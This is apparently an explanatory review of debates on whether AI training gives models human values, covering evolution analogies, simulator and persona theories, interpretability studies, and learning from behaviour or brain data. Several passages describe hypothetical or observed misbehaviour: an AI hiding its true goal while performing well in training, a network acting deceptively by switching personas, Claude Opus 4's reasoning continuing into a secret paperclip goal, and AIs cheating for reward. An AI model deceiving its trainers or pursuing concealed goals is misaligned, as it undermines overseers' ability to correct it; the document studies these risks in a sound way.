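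Taylor's argument was about highly capable AI, and Taylor was not very worried about the language models of the time. Their training rewarded them for predicting the next token, which gave them no reason to sacrifice a good prediction for a later advantage.

### Contraception and sweet food

Yudkowsky and Soares often make their case with an example from human evolution. Natural selection gave people drives instead of a wish for descendants, but for a long time human ancestors acted almost as if they had that wish. They ate sweet, rich food when they could find it, and they had sex. Once people became clever enough to change their surroundings, they could have planned their meals and sex lives around leaving descendants, but they invented ice cream and condoms instead.

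Before contraception, wanting sex and wanting descendants led to much the same behaviour, as premise 2 would suggest. Yudkowsky gives a reason to expect the gap between such goals to widen as a mind becomes more capable. False beliefs lead to failed predictions almost everywhere, so a mind keeps getting evidence against them, but it gets no comparable correction for a goal that fits all the feedback so far. Its skills may therefore carry over to new situations even when the good behaviour its trainers saw does not.

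*The Standard Analogy*, by Zack Davis, presents both sides of this dispute as a dialogue between an optimist, Simplicia, and a pessimist, Doomimir. Simplicia's best point is that natural selection gave very sparse feedback. That feedback depended only on which genes spread, so any drive that happened to help them spread could take hold. Developers, by contrast, can specify billions of outputs that a model should produce, which leaves far fewer ways to succeed. This objection to premise 2 seems right for ordinary situations, but it is much weaker for situations that never occur in the data. Doomimir makes the related point that ancestral humans would also have looked as if they were pursuing fitness quite well.

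Simplicia also points out that breeders got loyal dogs by selecting for loyalty. Doomimir replies that when breeders chose the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia thinks a careful breeder could have predicted this. Both examples fit the idea that selection produces whatever it actually rewards, so the question is how often developers will notice they are rewarding the wrong thing.

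Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, thinks the example of evolution should carry almost no weight. Natural selection shaped people's values only indirectly, through their reward circuits. Training an AI directly changes the network that does the thinking, so Pope considers it much more like the learning a person does in one lifetime than like evolution. We also have far more cases of lifetime learning to study, since there are billions of people and only one human species.

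Two more of Pope's points apply to contraception. Human ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so natural selection had no way to make them want it. And each modern person learned from scratch in the modern world, so their behaviour doesn't show what happens when a mind finishes training in one environment and then moves to another. Within a single life, people's values are usually closely related to what they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without dogs, however powerful that person becomes.

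Pope claims that the link between experience and values is regular enough to learn from. He doesn't claim that people value reward itself. Most people would refuse to press a button that gave them endless pleasure if it also killed someone they loved. He also rejects attempts to defend evolution as a guide to other aspects of AI development, in a reply to a critic in the comments on *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*.

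If Pope is right, the evidence Yudkowsky and Soares favour most doesn't support the argument, but its premises could still be true. His preferred comparison even draws attention to premise 4. A child who learns to love dogs has enjoyed their warmth and company, while an AI learns about dogs from its errors in predicting what people write about them.

Steven Byrnes agrees with much of Pope's criticism, but in *“Sharp Left Turn” Discourse* (2025) he argues that a pessimistic lesson still holds. He replaces evolution with an imaginary designer, Ev, who builds the first humans 100,000 years ago and wants them to pass on their genes. Ev gives them a learning algorithm and sensible inborn drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to injury, tests them in the Africa of the time, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, they are drinking Coca-Cola, exploring video game worlds and taking drugs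 to suppress the appetites she gave them.

Each of these people learned within one lifetime, as Pope wants, and Ev designed the process herself. She is still surprised, because her humans kept inventing things that did not exist when she tested them. An AI that makes its own discoveries could likewise create unfamiliar situations in which its values differ from ours, and its developers could not have tested it in those situations in advance.

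Some writers reply that Ev should be fairly pleased, since there are billions of people and most still want children. Byrnes answers that this depends on what Ev was hoping for, which the story leaves open. He also considers a better reply, that Ev went away for 100,000 years, while developers can watch their systems and correct them. This bears directly on premise 1, because a developer who keeps watching can keep giving feedback as new situations arise. It works only if people continue to understand what the AI is doing well enough to judge it, and Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic about that.

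### Learning the concepts first

Natural selection could not make people want genetic fitness before they had the concept. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that language models, by contrast, learn what people mean by honesty, helpfulness and harm from pretraining on human text, before anyone rewards them for anything. It may then be easier for reward training to produce motives based on those concepts than to produce strange new ones.

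This is probably the strongest objection to the argument as it applies to language models, and it bears mainly on premises 3 and 4. Later training starts from a network full of human ideas, which is much less alien than the argument suggests. Carlsmith also thinks pessimists read the evidence unevenly. They count it as a bad sign when an AI does something strange in an unfamiliar situation, but rarely count it as a good sign when an AI behaves well in one, which happens often. When AI systems have misbehaved, it has mostly been for reasons people can understand, such as finishing a task.

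Understanding a value is different from having it. A commenter on Taylor's essay, *A case for AI alignment being difficult*, says that language models already model human values very well, at least as people express them in words. Taylor's argument allows for this, because it distinguishes what people say from what they want. Carlsmith grants that a system can understand values without caring about them, and he finds it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if we really understood them. He claims only that having the concepts early makes human-like motives more likely.

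John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks an AI that had learned from something other than text would still have many human concepts. According to his natural abstraction hypothesis, the world makes some ways of dividing it up more useful than others, so very different minds will tend to form the same concepts. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he suggests that this is his main disagreement with Yudkowsky, and gives Yudkowsky's side a probability of perhaps 10 to 20 percent.

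Yudkowsky replied in the comments that he would not be surprised to find something like the concept of an electron inside an AI. He expects much less overlap for concepts that depend on the mind using them, such as whether something is easy to understand, and he thinks human values are among these. One commenter answered that any system good at predicting people will need to represent what they value, however odd those values are from the outside, but saw little reason to expect the system to adopt them. Shared concepts make it possible to direct an AI toward human values, but they don't do so on their own. Natural selection could not have directed our ancestors toward genetic fitness in this way, because they had no concept of it.

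### Gains from cooperation

Different histories might also lead to similar values because some ways of treating others work well for almost anyone. This is an objection to premise 3. In a standard game, two players each choose whether to cooperate. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 5. In a single round, a selfish player does best by not cooperating. But suppose the game can continue and the other player uses a strategy called tit for tat, which is to cooperate first and then copy whatever the selfish player did last. If the chance of another round is always at least two in three, the selfish player does best by cooperating every time.

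The result doesn't depend on having a human brain, so aliens and AI systems could learn to keep promises and share gains too. But this happens only if the players expect to meet again and each can punish the other for cheating. An AI that no longer needed anything from people would have no such reason to cooperate with them.

The game doesn't require kindness either. Like the calculating promise-keeper in Soares's argument, a player who cares only about points will cheat once they learn that the next round is the last.

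## Does learning to predict human text give a model human values?

In pretraining, a language model gets feedback only on how well it predicts the next token, not on whether it is kind, honest or useful. If a base model has human values, it got them by learning to predict what people write.

### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a predictor doesn't have to resemble the people it predicts. (GPT is the family of language models behind ChatGPT.) His main premise is that predicting a text is a different and harder task than writing it. For example, a person can write "10403 = 101 × 103" just by multiplying 101 by 103. A model reading from left to right sees 10403 first and has to find its factors to predict the rest, which is far harder when the numbers are large. A reporter can wait to see who wins an election, but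 a model predicting the report has to forecast the winner.

Yudkowsky adds a second premise, that a mind trained on a different and harder task probably won't think the way humans do. He compares the model to an actress who plays someone prone to mistakes. She has to work out which mistakes that person would make, which she can do without being prone to them herself. His essay is about how models think, but the same reasoning applies to values, since an actress can play a kind person without being kind.

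A long reply posted beneath the essay accepts that training on prediction can keep rewarding improvement beyond the human level, but denies that this shows what kind of mind the model will have. Human brains also try to predict their sensory input, and that task has no upper limit either. To find the Higgs boson, physicists had to predict the results of enormous numbers of particle collisions, and they did so with ordinary human brains. The reply argues that whether a model thinks like a person depends on what data it predicts, how it is built and how much computation it can use. It adds that the easiest way to predict someone's systematic errors is often to reproduce the reasoning that leads to them, while random slips are so hard to predict that a model with limited resources would not learn to do it.

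Another commenter imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see an encrypted version of your opponent's move before choosing your own. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which may be harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a system that wins a third of its games may be choosing at random. The difficulty of doing a task perfectly is therefore weak evidence about a system that does it imperfectly.

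Yudkowsky is right about the prediction task, but his examples don't show much about the mind of a model trained on it. Language models often solve hard problems better when they first write out the steps a person might take. In those cases, a model gets the right answer partly by imitating human reasoning. If motives guide that reasoning in people, the model may partly pick up those motives too.

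The blogger Scott Alexander also warns against inferring a mind's nature from its training objective. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026), he points out that natural selection favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet someone doing a sum thinks about numbers, not about having children. Likewise, a system trained to predict tokens need not be thinking about tokens. He then revises the comparison, saying that the closest counterpart to evolution is the AI company, which designs the learning process. Next-token prediction is more like what the brain does within a lifetime, when it predicts the next sensation and adjusts if it was wrong.

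Alexander is answering people who deny that language models really think, so he says little about values. If he is right, a language model doesn't necessarily care about predicting text, just as people don't necessarily care about leaving descendants. But that doesn't mean it cares about what people care about. Besides learning by prediction, human brains have inborn rewards, such as relief from hunger and the pleasure of being liked. Two minds could both learn by prediction and still want different things because only one had these rewards.

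### One network, many characters

In 2022, a pseudonymous writer called janus proposed thinking of language models as simulators. On this account, the network is like a law of physics, and the characters in its text are like the objects that obey the law. The network doesn't favour one character over another, just as a law of physics doesn't favour one object over another. It will continue a story about a nurse or a smuggler, and will write that either of them fails if that seems the likely outcome.

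To continue a text, a good predictor has to work out who is likely to be acting in it:

P(action | text) = Σ P(character | text) × P(action | character)

Take again the seven people in ten who always return a lost wallet and the three who never do. Suppose the text mentions that the finder once kept extra change a cashier had handed over by mistake, which 5 percent of the returners and 60 percent of the keepers would do. The chance that this finder is a returner falls from 0.7 to

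(0.7 × 0.05) / (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.6) ≈ 0.16

The model should now predict a return only 16 percent of the time. It has learned something about the character, but its own attitude to theft, if it has one, hasn't changed.

Janus doubts that a base model has anything like the life that Yudkowsky's actress has offstage. In pretraining, a model's predictions don't affect what text it sees next, so it gains nothing by trying to influence events.

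Marks and colleagues build on the simulator idea in their persona selection model, which holds that post-training mainly selects and refines one character, the Assistant. They describe a range of views about what else might be in the network. At one extreme, the network is a "shoggoth" (a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories) that has its own alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own.

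Intermediate cases are also possible. Suppose a base model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever someone asks about those Olympics. The system as a whole would be deceptive, even though neither character lies. Knowing every character's values would therefore not be enough to predict what the system does.

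Marks and colleagues ran a test bearing on whose preferences a model expresses. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user is about to flip a coin to decide whether Claude will work out a probability with dice, one of its favourite tasks, if it lands heads, or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply if it lands tails. The message stops just before the result, so the model has to continue the user's words instead of the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 versions of the test, it generally favoured the result that led to its preferred task, while its base model usually gave each result about 50 percent.

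A good predictor should give each outcome a 50 percent probability, since the coin is presumably fair. Post-training therefore made the model's prediction here worse by shifting it toward the outcome that suits the Assistant. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may affect whatever the network writes. In either case, this preference did not come from pretraining alone.

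### What researchers find inside the network

As a network processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A concept often corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Researchers can measure how far the activations point in that direction, or shift them along it and see how the model's behaviour changes.

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and compared the models' activations. The roles differed mainly along one direction in the activations, which tracked how closely a role resembled the default Assistant. When Lu and colleagues took this direction from two post-trained models and added it to the base models they came from, the base models more often continued the words "My job is to" as therapists, consultants and similar professionals. They also more often described themselves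 as friendly or kind. This suggests that developers build the Assistant largely out of helpful people whom the base model can already portray. But in long conversations about a user's emotional troubles or the nature of AI, models tended to drift away from the Assistant character.

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents preference itself. They gave Google's Gemma-3-27B many choices between pairs of tasks and scored each task by how often the model chose it. They found a direction that predicted the scores of new tasks with a correlation of 0.87. Adding this direction to the activations for one task's text and subtracting it from those for the other raised the chance that the model chose the first task to about 99 percent, and doing the reverse lowered it to about 1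 percent.

They then told the model to play an evil character and compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless tasks on the same topics. As a check, they trained a second predictor on the output of a separate model that only encodes what a text says. The table shows the average score of the harmful tasks minus that of the harmless ones:

| | As the Assistant | As the evil character |
|---|---|---|
| Preference direction in Gemma | −4.52 | +1.15 |
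| Predictor using only the text | −3.23 | −1.01 |

When Gemma played the Assistant, its preference direction favoured harmless tasks, and when it played the evil character, the same direction favoured harmful ones. The text-only predictor favoured harmless tasks in both cases, so the content of the conversation doesn't easily explain the switch. The network seems to represent "good" in a way that is partly shared between characters, and the character it is playing determines what counts as good.

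Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of the fixed preferences one might expect if a shoggoth were behind all the characters. However, their method might miss such preferences, and their results were weaker on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, where adding the direction did not control choices in the same way. A direction found in that model's Assistant also predicted almost nothing about the preferences of a version that further training had turned into a sadist.

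Base models already represent emotions too. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can read emotional content as accurately from base models' activations as from those of post-trained models. But recognising an emotion in a text is different from having it. Anthropic researchers found 171 emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence what it writes, and they called these functional emotions without claiming that Claude feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have much broader effects. Fear, for instance, changes what a person pays attention to, how fast they decide and what they are motivated to do, and Claude's emotion concepts did not produce changes like these.

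After post-training, the Assistant has a special status among the characters a model can play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) finds that when a small Gemma model plays another role, it keeps a core of the Assistant's features and adds the role's own. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) discusses evidence that some post-trained models can recognise their own writing, while base models cannot. It interprets this as recognition of the Assistant's style, and concludes that if such a model has a self, that self is the Assistant.

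*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) defines personas as stable profiles that people can interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. By that standard, the Assistant is a reasonable candidate for having values. Finding a candidate in a base model is harder, because the model can portray very different people from one page to the next. Pretraining seems to enable a network to act on almost anyone's values without committing it to any of them.

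### Turning observations into behaviour

Steven Byrnes thinks pretraining passes on human behaviour in a way that has no counterpart in human learning. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he points out that training a model to predict a word in a given context also makes it more likely to output that word in the same context. A person who hears someone apologise may learn to expect apologies, but to apologise, their brain must send commands to their mouth, and it has no simple way to turn the expectation into those commands.

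Byrnes holds that people imitate others because they want to, and may avoid a hobby because someone they despise has taken it up. He imagines someone without any social drives watching a man queue for ice cream. The observer learns what the man wants and where to get ice cream, but this gives them a reason to join the queue only if they already like ice cream. A base model continues a text about queuing by writing about people who queue, without needing a desire to imitate them.

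Byrnes thinks this explains why current language models generally seem nice. Kindness in human writing is usually not part of a scheme, so a model that learns the whole pattern will usually go on being kind too. It also learns the desires, habits and beliefs behind the behaviour. He is therefore much less worried about imitation than about training by reward, although he warns that a model may not extend what it has learned to new situations as a person would.

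Byrnes uses admittedly made-up numbers to show how much a model owes to imitation. A network might start with a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing a correct proof of a hard theorem. The chance might rise to 0.1 percent after pretraining and 30 percent after all later training. Pretraining would then have doubled the chance of success about 156 times, and the later training about 8 times. The later training still makes the difference between a model that nearly always fails and one that often succeeds, so a small amount of further training can matter a great deal even if most of a model's behaviour comes from people.

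One reader objected that children also absorb things without any reward, such as the idea that hidden objects still exist, and might absorb kindness the same way. Byrnes replied that newly hatched chicks act as if hidden objects still exist, without any experience that could have taught them this. He also argued that kindness can't be just a background assumption, because people everywhere know they could be unkind.

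If Byrnes is right about both people and models, pretraining can pass on human values without passing on what produced them. Someone who enjoys being liked keeps learning how to treat people whenever they join a new group. A pretrained model has learned much of what such people learned, but it may have nothing like that enjoyment to keep it learning in the same way.

### Knowing what people value and caring about it

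In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI risk, argued that language models had made part of the alignment problem easier than Yudkowsky and others had expected. Early writers on AI risk often stressed how hard it would be to write down a function that measures how good an outcome is by human standards. Barnett pointed out that people could now describe an outcome to GPT-4 and get a judgement about as sensible as an ordinary person's. He argued that this gave developers a usable specification of human values, which they could use to train other systems, for instance, but he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about its judgements.

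Yudkowsky and others replied that they had always expected advanced AI to understand human values, and that the hard part was getting it to act on them. In the discussion that followed, one defender of this view imagined developers who want an AI to make as much diamond as possible. He argued that an AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi, but believed that making diamonds was the best way to be allowed to do so, would do just as well in training as one that wanted diamonds. He also argued that abilities tend to support one another, while having half of human values does not lead an AI to acquire the other half.

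A critic answered that developers can supply that push. An AI that has learned never to lie will lose reward when the right answer is to lie to a murderer about where a victim is hiding, so further feedback can replace a crude principle with a finer one. This seems right for the cases that training covers. It doesn't rule out the AI that secretly wants digits of pi, since that AI would learn the finer principle too.

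Pretraining rewards accurate predictions of a torturer's next sentence exactly as much as accurate predictions of a nurse's. It isn't designed to make a model care. A model's preferences can also change while its knowledge stays the same. The model Gilg and colleagues studied could presumably tell harmful tasks from harmless ones whether or not it was playing an evil character, but its preference between them depended on the role.

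Still, knowing and doing are more closely connected in language models than in people. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, even though it had never been trained on examples of doing so. Anthropic similarly found that training its models on documents about the principles it sets out for Claude, and on stories about admirable AIs, improved their behaviour in situations very unlike those in the texts. A language model can come closer to becoming generous by reading that it is generous than people usually can, because what it learns about its character influences how it predicts that character will act.

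Barnett therefore seems right that pretraining supplies much of what developers need to specify human values, but the pessimists are right that this doesn't make a model care about those values. There may be no single answer to whether a base model cares, because the answer changes with the character it is simulating.

### What text leaves out and distorts

Even a perfect predictor would learn about people only through what they wrote, and writing is an uneven record of what people value:

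- A minority of people write most of the text. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of adult American Twitter users wrote 80 percent of that group's tweets. Most people who have ever lived left no writing at all.
- People behave differently online. They may be anonymous, or performing for an audience, and platforms spread some kinds of message further than others. William Brady and colleagues found in 2017 that each additional word of moral outrage or other moral emotion in a political tweet raised the number of times people shared it by about 20 percent.
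- Writers edit. A considerate letter may have begun as an angry one, but the model sees only the version that the writer sent. It misses the moment at which the writer decided to be considerate.
- Much of the text is fiction, and stories need conflict. Byrnes also mentions dumps of raw data, which record nobody's choices.

Stories about AI may influence a model more than their share of its training text suggests, because post-training teaches the model that the Assistant is an AI. Many fictional AIs are villains. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about keeping a goal secret, it continued with a plan to make paperclips, a stock example from writing about AI risk. Marks and colleagues think post-training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged this goal. *Alignment Pretraining* points out that models are also trained on technical papers about AI systems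 that cheat to get rewards.

A good predictor can correct for some of the differences between what people write and how they behave. It learns to tell a diary from a novel, and a million angry comments need not make it predict anger at a family dinner. But it can do this only when some of the text shows how people behave in other settings. People rarely write about their routine choices, such as letting someone else have the last seat on a bus, and they may hide their motives or not know them. A model can infer some of this from what people did write, but pretraining on text provides no way to check those inferences against thoughts that nobody wrote down.

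## Would recordings of daily life or brain activity capture more of a person's values than text?

Researchers can train AI systems on more than text. They can log which button a volunteer presses in an experiment, film someone's whole day, track their eye movements or scan their brain. Each kind of recording captures something people leave out of their writing, but the more revealing kinds are harder to collect, so there is much less of that data.

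| Recording | What it adds about motives | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Choices in experiments | What people do when the options and payoffs are known | Why they do it, and what they would do if more were at stake |
| First-person video | Everyday choices that nobody writes down | Thoughts, bodily feelings, and life before filming began |
| Eye tracking and physiology | What holds people's attention and what stirs them | Whether they feel fear, desire or effort |
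| Brain imaging | Signs of value and doubt that may never reach behaviour | Single neurons, fast events, detail in small deep structures |
| Single-neuron recording | Precise signals from a few cells | The rest of the brain |
| Full emulation | In principle, everything in the brain that produces motives | Influences from outside the brain, unless someone copies those too |

### Learning from choices

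Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained a language model to predict what volunteers do in psychology experiments. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, covering about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. The experiments included memory tests and gambling on imaginary slot machines. Binz and colleagues started from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 and trained it to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions. They then tested the resulting model, Centaur, on participants whose data they had held back.

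Centaur's average loss was 0.44 nats per response, compared with 0.58 for Llama without the extra training and 0.56 for models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. A model that always gave the participant's actual response a probability of 64 percent would have a loss of 0.44, since e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64. The equivalent probabilities are 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the psychologists' models.

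Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. It was trained on a game about spaceships looking for treasure, and it still beat both rivals when the same game was about magic carpets. It predicted people's behavior fairly well in studies of moral decisions and economic games that were not in its training data. When it played a game by itself, some of its runs resembled those of people who plan ahead, and others resembled those of people who repeat whatever was rewarded last time. So it had learned something about how people differ, not only what the average person does.

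Centaur may not reach these answers the way people do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* finds that much of its advantage comes from patterns in the order of a person's earlier choices. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had predicted people best. When they deleted everything except the keys a participant had pressed, Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on two of the four. When they removed only the instructions, or replaced them with an order to press J every time, it beat those models on all four. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't really understand the tasks.

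The test with the order to press J is weaker evidence against Centaur than it looks. The transcript still showed the participant pressing other keys, so a good predictor of that participant should have ignored the order. Centaur also predicted people better with the original instructions than without them. But the test with only the key presses is hard to dismiss. If someone tends to repeat their last choice, a model can predict them quite well without any information about the options, and therefore without representing what the person wants.

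Other critics point to behaviour no person could produce. O'Grady (2025), reporting for *Science*, mentions that Centaur can recall far more digits than a person could and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that a model like this could fit almost any behaviour, human or not, and calls it a model of behaviour without cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system with no cognition could pass a comparison based only on outputs. These criticisms don't make Centaur a poor predictor, but they do mean that 10 million choices were not enough to make a network choose as people do, at least when the network started out as a language model.

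Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, tried to learn the motive behind people's choices. They used inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system looks for a reward function that would explain the observed actions and then pursues that reward itself. Their data came from 300 American adults (190 identified as White and 110 as Latino) playing a cooking game. Players earned 10 points for each onion soup they delivered in a 60-second round. A second cook, secretly controlled by the computer, had to walk much further for onions. Players could leave an onion on a bridge for this cook, but doing so took time.

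In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup and White players 0.14, though people within each group varied a great deal. The system trained on the Latino players learned a reward function that put more value on the other cook having an onion than the one learned from the White players. It was also more generous in six new kitchen layouts. When Oliveira and colleagues gave both systems a different task, in which they could donate money to a poorer agent, the system trained on the Latino players donated more often.

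That last result is the most interesting because onions and money have little in common on the surface. But the researchers made the connection by hand. They told the system that "the other agent has an onion" was a case of "the other agent has the resource", and added a penalty for running out of money. They acknowledge that the stakes were low and that they tested only one kind of altruism.

A player might share an onion out of kindness or a sense of fairness, or to avoid looking selfish. Players who received help in the second round shared more in the third, which suggests that some of them were returning a favour. A fixed value for the other cook's onions can't represent that motive, because it doesn't depend on who helped whom before.

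### Five years of first-person video

In 2024, *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* proposed recording people's ordinary lives instead of observing them in experiments, where researchers invent the situations. A thousand volunteers would wear cameras for 14 hours a day over five years. Together they would produce about 2,900 years of footage, more than ten times what one well-known video model was trained on. A network would then learn to predict what a particular person does next from everything their camera had recorded so far.

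The proposal puts the cost at about $1.4 million:

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| 1,000 recording devices at $300 each | $300,000 |
| Storage for 77,000 terabytes at $10 each | $770,000 |
| Recruiting and managing volunteers for five years | $300,000 |

The last figure looks far too low, since it allows only $60 per volunteer per year. The total also leaves out the cost of training a model. Still, even ten times the total would be small for an AI company, so money is probably not the main obstacle. Privacy may be, because volunteers would film everyone they met. Volunteers would also be likely to switch the camera off during arguments, illness or temptation, when their choices would reveal the most about their values.

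Video from a camera clipped to a person's shirt would record many things that text misses, such as who gives up a seat on the bus and how the same person deals with the same temptation hundreds of times. But the camera points away from the wearer, so it would miss their facial expressions. Five years of footage from an adult's life would also leave out the childhood in which many of their values formed.

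Most of what a camera records is not about the wearer. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli et al., 2024) cites an estimate that a wide range of human behaviour carries at most about 10 bits of information per second. The proposal allows 3 gigabytes per hour of video, or about 6.7 million bits per second. If both figures are roughly right, at most about one bit in 670,000 concerns what the wearer does. Training a network to predict the whole video would mean training it almost entirely to predict walls, traffic and other people. One reader of the proposal similarly complained that most video contains little information and that a text description could replace it.

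In *Unique Lives, Shared World*, Han, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2025) trained 20 vision models, each on video from a single person's point of view. The longest recordings ran to 38 hours over one week. Each model had to fill in missing parts of one view of a scene using another view of it. Models trained on different lives represented the shapes and distances of things in much the same way, presumably because all these people lived in the same physical world. The result shows that a network can learn a lot from video of someone's life without learning anything about what that person wants. It doesn't show that video contains nothing about motives, because the training task rewarded only a grasp of geometry.

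Developers could partly avoid this problem by scoring the network only on the wearer's actions, just as Binz and colleagues scored only the participants' responses. At 10 bits per second, five years of footage would then contain up to about 115 megabytes of information about each person, which is a lot, but it would cover only their behaviour.

### One behaviour, several possible goals

*Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* predicts that any network that performed well on footage at this scale would have to use algorithms very similar to those in the human brain. If so, the network would presumably share the wearer's motives too.

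Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give a reason to doubt that behaviour can reveal motives on its own. They describe a person with two parts, a reward function R, which says what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions. The planner includes all the person's mistakes and biases. Together they produce a policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

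π = p(R)

An observer sees π and wants to know R. But many different pairs of p and R produce the same π.

Suppose Maria chooses between fruit and cake twice a day. She always takes fruit in the morning and cake in the evening. All of the following explanations fit:

| What Maria wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Fruit at any time (fruit +1, cake −1) | Well in the morning, badly in the evening |
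| Cake at any time (cake +1, fruit −1) | Badly in the morning, well in the evening |
| Fruit in the morning and cake in the evening | Always well |
| Cake in the morning and fruit in the evening | Always badly |
| Nothing | From habit, whatever she wants |

Watching Maria for another five years would not show which row is right, because every row already predicts her behaviour perfectly. But the difference matters to anyone who wants to help her, because a helper who believed the first row would hide the cake in the evening, while one who believed the second would serve it for breakfast.

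Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Changing the first row into the second takes almost no extra code, because it only requires reversing what Maria wants and reversing her planning. The last three rows are even simpler, because each can be built from just a description of what she does.

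The explanation most people would find reasonable is probably much more complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To work out what those people thought a bottle of wine was worth, an observer would have to decide how much of each bid was a mistake and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

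Asking Maria doesn't strictly solve the problem either, because her answer is also behaviour, and she may be lying or wrong about herself. Yet people often agree when they judge each other's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation alone, such as what counts as roughly rational behaviour. An AI would need similar assumptions.

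Language models may have many of them. Human writing is full of people calling each other's choices weak, foolish or wise, and a model could apply the same standards to Maria. Someone still has to decide that those standards are the right ones, so the formal result holds, but it seems much less worrying in ordinary cases than it first appears. It matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that such judgements vary between cultures and even within one person.

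### Copying the whole person

An imitator doesn't need to know which row is correct. It can copy Maria's goals and mistakes together, eating fruit in the morning and cake in the evening whichever explanation is true. This is an advantage over inverse reinforcement learning, in which a wrong guess about someone's mistakes leads to a wrong guess about what they want. *Lifelogging for Alignment & Immortality* argues that an accurate copy would be no more misaligned than the person it came from.

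The advantage depends on the copy being accurate in situations nobody recorded. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, while even five years of video covers only some of them. Suppose a doctor offers Maria a drug that would remove her craving for cake. She will probably take it if the first row is true, but she has no reason to if the third is true. A network that had reproduced all her recorded meals might accept or refuse the drug.

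According to the proposal, with enough footage, only a network that works like Maria's brain could predict her so well. More footage would rule out many alternatives. But a network can predict people well from the order of their choices, as Centaur did, and five years of footage would contain many habits that a network could use in a similar way. Training on behaviour also leaves a network more freedom than training on measurements of the brain, as is acknowledged in the proposal. No experiment yet supports the proposal's expectation that the network would learn human-like algorithms.

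Copying also limits the system's usefulness, because a perfect copy of Maria makes her mistakes, including the ones she would like to stop making. Developers still have to separate her goals from her mistakes to build a system that pursues her goals better than she does, or one that helps her.

### Signals people do not control

When behaviour has several possible explanations, signals from the person's body or brain might narrow them down. Eye movements and other bodily signals are the easiest to record. If Maria stares at the cake for ten seconds before taking the fruit, she is less likely to be acting from habit. Eye tracking also shows which part of a scene someone is using, which they often can't explain themselves. In one experiment that Mineault and colleagues describe, people clicked on the parts of a picture that mattered for recognising it. Researchers then trained vision models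 to give weight to the same parts, and the models became harder to fool with small changes to the picture.

Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, suggests adding heart rate, skin conductance and facial muscle activity, which would be useful because people find them hard to fake. But a racing heart can come from fear, excitement or climbing stairs, and Maria's long look at the cake could mean longing or disgust at herself. Such signals are much better evidence that something matters to a person at that moment than of what it is or why it matters.

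### Training networks to match brains

Researchers could also train a network to reproduce brain activity. In *WBE and DRL*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern develops this idea from suggestions by the online commentator starspawn0, and presents it as a middle way between building AI from scratch and emulating a particular person's brain. Many people would look at the same pictures while a machine recorded their brain activity, and a single "seed" network would learn to match the recordings.

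The aim is not to copy any one of these people, or even their average. Gwern treats each brain as a slightly different version of one general algorithm and wants the seed to capture that algorithm. The method borrows from a technique called MAML, which looks for a network that can adapt quickly to new tasks. Here each person is a task. Gwern describes the procedure in words, but in the usual MAML notation it would look like this:

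- Mismatch with person i: Lᵢ(θ) = average over pictures x of ‖f(x; θ) − bᵢ(x)‖²
- Seed after one step of training on person i: θᵢ = θ − a∇Lᵢ(θ)
- Best seed: the θ that makes the sum of Lᵢ(θᵢ) over all people as small as possible

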